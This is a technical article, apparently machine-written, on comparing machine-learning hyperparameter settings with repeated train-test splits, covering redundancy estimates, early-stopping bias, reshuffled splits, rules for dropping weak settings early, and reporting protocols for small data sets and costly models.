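A high gain doesn't indicate a good model. One of the four image networks, a transformer, had a gain of 8.6 although it often learned almost nothing and its average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. Because $\delta$ subtracts each model's own true error, the gain doesn't measure how much the true error varies between training samples. A developer who wants the expected risk of a setting also has to account for that variation.

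### Deciding after a few splits whether to continue

A developer can't calculate the gain without a huge reserve of labelled data. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic called the redundancy, which needs only the first few splits. For each pair of splits, the program takes the examples that both held out and calculates the correlation between the two models' losses on them. It averages this correlation over the pairs and multiplies it by the test fraction. With a redundancy of $\omega$, the gain is roughly

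$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

If a fifth of the data is held out and all the models fail on the same examples, $\omega$ is 0.2 and 20 splits give a gain of about 4.2. If the same fraction is held out but the models' losses have a correlation of only 0.3, $\omega$ is 0.06 and the gain is about 9.3. The formula leaves out the effect of examples that test one model and train another. Developers cannot estimate this effect from their own data, so Eve and colleagues use the redundancy only to decide whether to continue.

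They recommend measuring redundancy after three splits, or after five for a steadier value. In a test on 243 simulated combinations of data and model, with the analysis fixed in advance, none of the runs whose redundancy after three splits was in the highest third reached a gain of 10 or more with 20 splits. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop. Only 34% of the runs in the lowest third reached a gain of 7, so low redundancy means only that further splits may be worthwhile.

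The statistic works only for measures averaged over examples, such as accuracy or squared error, so it cannot be used with AUC. It is also unreliable with fewer than about 20 training examples, but at those sizes every model in the simulations still benefited from using more than five splits.

### Keeping early stopping from distorting the comparison

Extra splits don't remove the bias that comes from using the same examples to decide when to stop training and to score the result. Several methods avoid that bias, but each has a drawback.

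The developer can use one held-out set to decide when to stop training and another to score the chosen checkpoint, but each set then has fewer examples. Suppose the developer halves the held-out fifth in the running example, and the split variance comes mainly from the number of comparison examples. The split variance then doubles to 8.0, and the variance of a paired difference rises from 2.8 to 3.6. Detecting a one-point gap takes 29 independent pairs instead of 22, even if the smaller stopping set adds no noise.

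Swapping the two halves recovers much of this loss. The program picks a checkpoint on the first half and scores it on the second, then does the reverse and averages the two scores. Chang and colleagues used both directions to measure the optimism of checkpoint scores. Swapping takes no extra training if the program has saved every checkpoint's predictions, but the run has to last long enough for the program to pick a checkpoint on each half.

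Nested cross-validation uses an outer loop to hold out data for scoring and an inner loop to do all the stopping and tuning on the rest. This gives a fair score for the whole procedure, but not for any one setting, since each outer split may pick a different one. It also requires many training runs. For example, searching 12 candidates with three inner folds and refitting the winner takes $12 \times 3 + 1 = 37$ runs per outer split, or 740 for 20 splits.

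Bouthillier and colleagues compare how many training runs are needed if the hyperparameter search is repeated for every evaluation or run only once. With $k$ evaluations and $T$ trials per search, repeating the search takes roughly $kT$ runs, while searching once takes roughly $k+T$. For 100 evaluations and 200 trials per search, that is 20,000 runs against 300. Searching once introduces its own bias, because the chosen setting may suit the split on which the developer tuned it better than it suits other splits.

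The developer can use pilot runs to fix the number of epochs, by running early stopping a few times under each setting, averaging the chosen epochs, and training all later runs for that long. In the parabola example, a single chosen epoch has a standard deviation of 5 and leaves the true error 0.25 points above its minimum on average. If the best epoch is the same in every run, averaging five independent choices cuts the variance to a fifth and the average excess error to 0.05 points.

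The pilots use up runs, but in the running example the precision hardly changes. Twenty early-stopped runs per setting give a standard error of 0.54, while five pilots and 15 fixed-length runs give 0.53. The later runs also need no stopping set, and their scores aren't inflated by choosing a checkpoint, provided that the comparison examples played no part in the pilots. Each setting needs its own pilots, and if they give a poor length, every later run of that setting uses it.

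**Keeping the final checkpoint** requires no pilot runs or stopping set, and the fine-tuning evidence from Chang and colleagues did not establish that choosing a checkpoint works better. But the length of training then becomes part of the setting, so a comparison after ten epochs can favour a learning rate only because it trains faster.

**Refitting on all the data.** After the comparison, the developer trains the chosen setting on every example, for a length taken from the earlier runs. This uses the examples that had been held out for stopping and scoring, but leaves none for checking the new model. If the earlier runs fitted on 640 examples and the final one fits on 1,000, the same number of epochs also means 56% more training steps. Measuring the refitted model's performance requires a test set that was not used in any earlier step. In the searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed,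 for example, the programs retrained on all the available data and scored the result on 5,000 separate examples.

### New splits for every setting

Nagler and colleagues found that drawing new splits for each hyperparameter setting, instead of scoring all settings on the same splits as is usually advised, often led to a better final model. The improvement was largest with a single holdout split per setting, which often became competitive with ordinary cross-validation while using much less computation. With other ways of splitting, the results were about as good as with fixed splits.

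This is surprising, because reshuffling gives up pairing. In the running example, the difference between two settings on one shared split has a variance of 2.8. If each setting gets its own random split of the same data, the variance is

$$2 \times 4.0 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 4.0 + 2.0 = 8.56,$$

and the standard deviation rises from 1.67 to 2.93 points. Any single comparison becomes much less reliable.

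A large search differs from a single comparison because similar settings share the same luck on a fixed validation set. If the set favours strong penalties, all the settings with strong penalties will look good, and trying more of them cannot correct the error. When each setting is scored on a new split, it has its own luck, so a broad region of good settings gets many separate chances to produce the winner. Schneider and colleagues call this hedging. In Nagler and colleagues' theory, the benefit depends on how the true errors vary between settings and how noisy the scores are, so it differs between problems.

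The benefit of reshuffling can be narrow. In Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis, it raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% across all conditions in the random searches. With a single holdout split and AUC as the measure, it lowered the odds by 23% and brought the final choice 0.0057 closer in AUC to the best setting tried. But it also made the winner's validation score more misleading, by a further 0.055, as one would expect if each score has more independent luck. Lévesque's study of 118 data sets likewise found that reshuffling helped most with a holdout split.

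Reshuffling is therefore a way to find a good setting with few training runs. A developer who wants to claim that one setting beats another should score both again on the same splits.

### Fewer folds for weak settings

Cross-validation spends as many runs on a hopeless setting as on a good one. Bergman and colleagues tested two rules for ending it early. Both compare a setting's average over the folds completed so far with the best setting found up to that point:

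- The aggressive rule drops a setting if its average is no higher than the best setting's average over all folds.
- The forgiving rule drops it only if its average is no higher than the best setting's worst single fold.

In one-hour random searches on 36 classification data sets, for neural networks and random forests with 3, 5 or 10 folds, full cross-validation tried 1,524 settings per search on average, the forgiving rule 4,076 and the aggressive rule 6,199. The forgiving rule matched the best validation score of full cross-validation on about 34 of the 36 data sets, and was about 2.1 times as fast on those.

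The aggressive rule failed to match that score on nearly half of the data sets, although it tried the most settings. In about 40% of the neural network cases, it ran only one fold of the best setting found by full cross-validation before dropping it. In the running example, with five folds, a setting one point better than the current best would have about a 32% chance of being behind after one fold. This is partly because the rule compares the new setting's score on one fold with the current best's average over five, so a difficult fold counts against the new setting. Comparing both settings on the same fold would lower the chance to 27%, which is still too high for a final decision.

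In the ten-fold searches, the improvement in validation scores carried over to test data for random forests but not for neural networks. Bergman and colleagues aimed to measure how well the rules solve the search problem rather than how well the chosen models generalise, so the time savings are better supported than the gains in model quality.

### A protocol for a small data set

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled examples and wants to know whether a learning rate of 0.003 is better than 0.01 for a small network. The developer can do at most 40 training runs.

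1. Before training, the developer writes down the measure, the smallest gap that would matter and the number of splits, here accuracy, one point and 20.
2. A program draws 20 random splits, each with 640 examples for fitting, 160 for stopping and 200 for comparison. It keeps the class proportions equal across the parts, and puts examples from the same patient or document in the same part.
3. Both learning rates run on every split, with a new seed for each split. The program stops training on the 160 examples and scores the chosen checkpoint on the 200.
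4. After five splits, the developer looks for failed runs and calculates the redundancy for each learning rate. If the losses have a correlation of 0.4, the redundancy is 0.08. Five splits then give a gain of about 3.8 and 20 would give 7.9, so it makes sense to continue.
5. After 20 splits, the developer averages the paired differences and calculates an interval with the correction for overlapping splits. If 0.003 is ahead by 1.2 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.6, the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.0.
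6. The developer refits the network with 0.003 on all 1,000 examples, for the median number of epochs from its 20 runs.

The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that 0.003 is better. It is still the sensible choice if both rates require the same compute, because its estimated performance is higher.

With 30 candidates instead of two, a search, for example with the forgiving rule, first has to select the best two or three, which the 20 splits can then compare. Their scores will still be somewhat too high because the search used the same 1,000 examples. An unbiased estimate of the winner's performance would require nested cross-validation or new data.

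The report on such an experiment should give:

- both average accuracies, the average difference, its interval and the method used to calculate it
- the score of every run, including failed ones
- the sizes of the three parts and how the program formed them
- the stopping rule and the range of epochs it chose
- the number of settings tried at any stage, including those dropped early
- the fact that the accuracies describe models fitted on 640 examples, while the final model used 1,000

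### A protocol for a model that can be trained only a few times

Now suppose the model is large, there is compute for six runs, and the comparison set has ten times as many examples as in the running example. The split variance of a paired difference falls from 0.8 to about 0.08, but the training noise stays the same. With three runs per setting and a fixed number of epochs, the standard error is 0.69 points with one shared split and 0.66 with a new split for each of the three pairs. Keeping a benchmark's standard split is therefore only slightly worse than using a new split for each pair.

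1. The developer compares only two settings, chosen from earlier work or from trials with a smaller model. Six settings with one run each would mostly rank the luck of six runs.
2. Both settings get a training length fixed in advance, and the developer keeps the final checkpoint. The examples that a stopping set would have taken go into fitting.
3. Each setting gets three runs with different seeds, and all six runs count. If one fails, the developer reports it and does not quietly replace it.
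4. The program saves the answer to every comparison example, so that the developer can estimate how much the difference would change with other examples.

Three differences give a very rough estimate of training noise. With typical values in this example, the average difference would have to be about 2.7 points to be significant, even before counting the uncertainty from the choice of comparison examples. If the size of the training noise is already known from many earlier runs of the same model, 1.4 points would be enough, with both kinds of noise included. The scores of old runs that differ only in their seeds are therefore worth keeping.

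The report should include all six scores, whether the split changed between runs, and the source of any noise estimate taken from earlier work. It should also include the smallest true gap that the experiment had a good chance of detecting. With the training noise known from earlier runs, that gap is about 1.9 points for 80% power, so either setting could still have a one-point advantage even if the result is "no significant difference".
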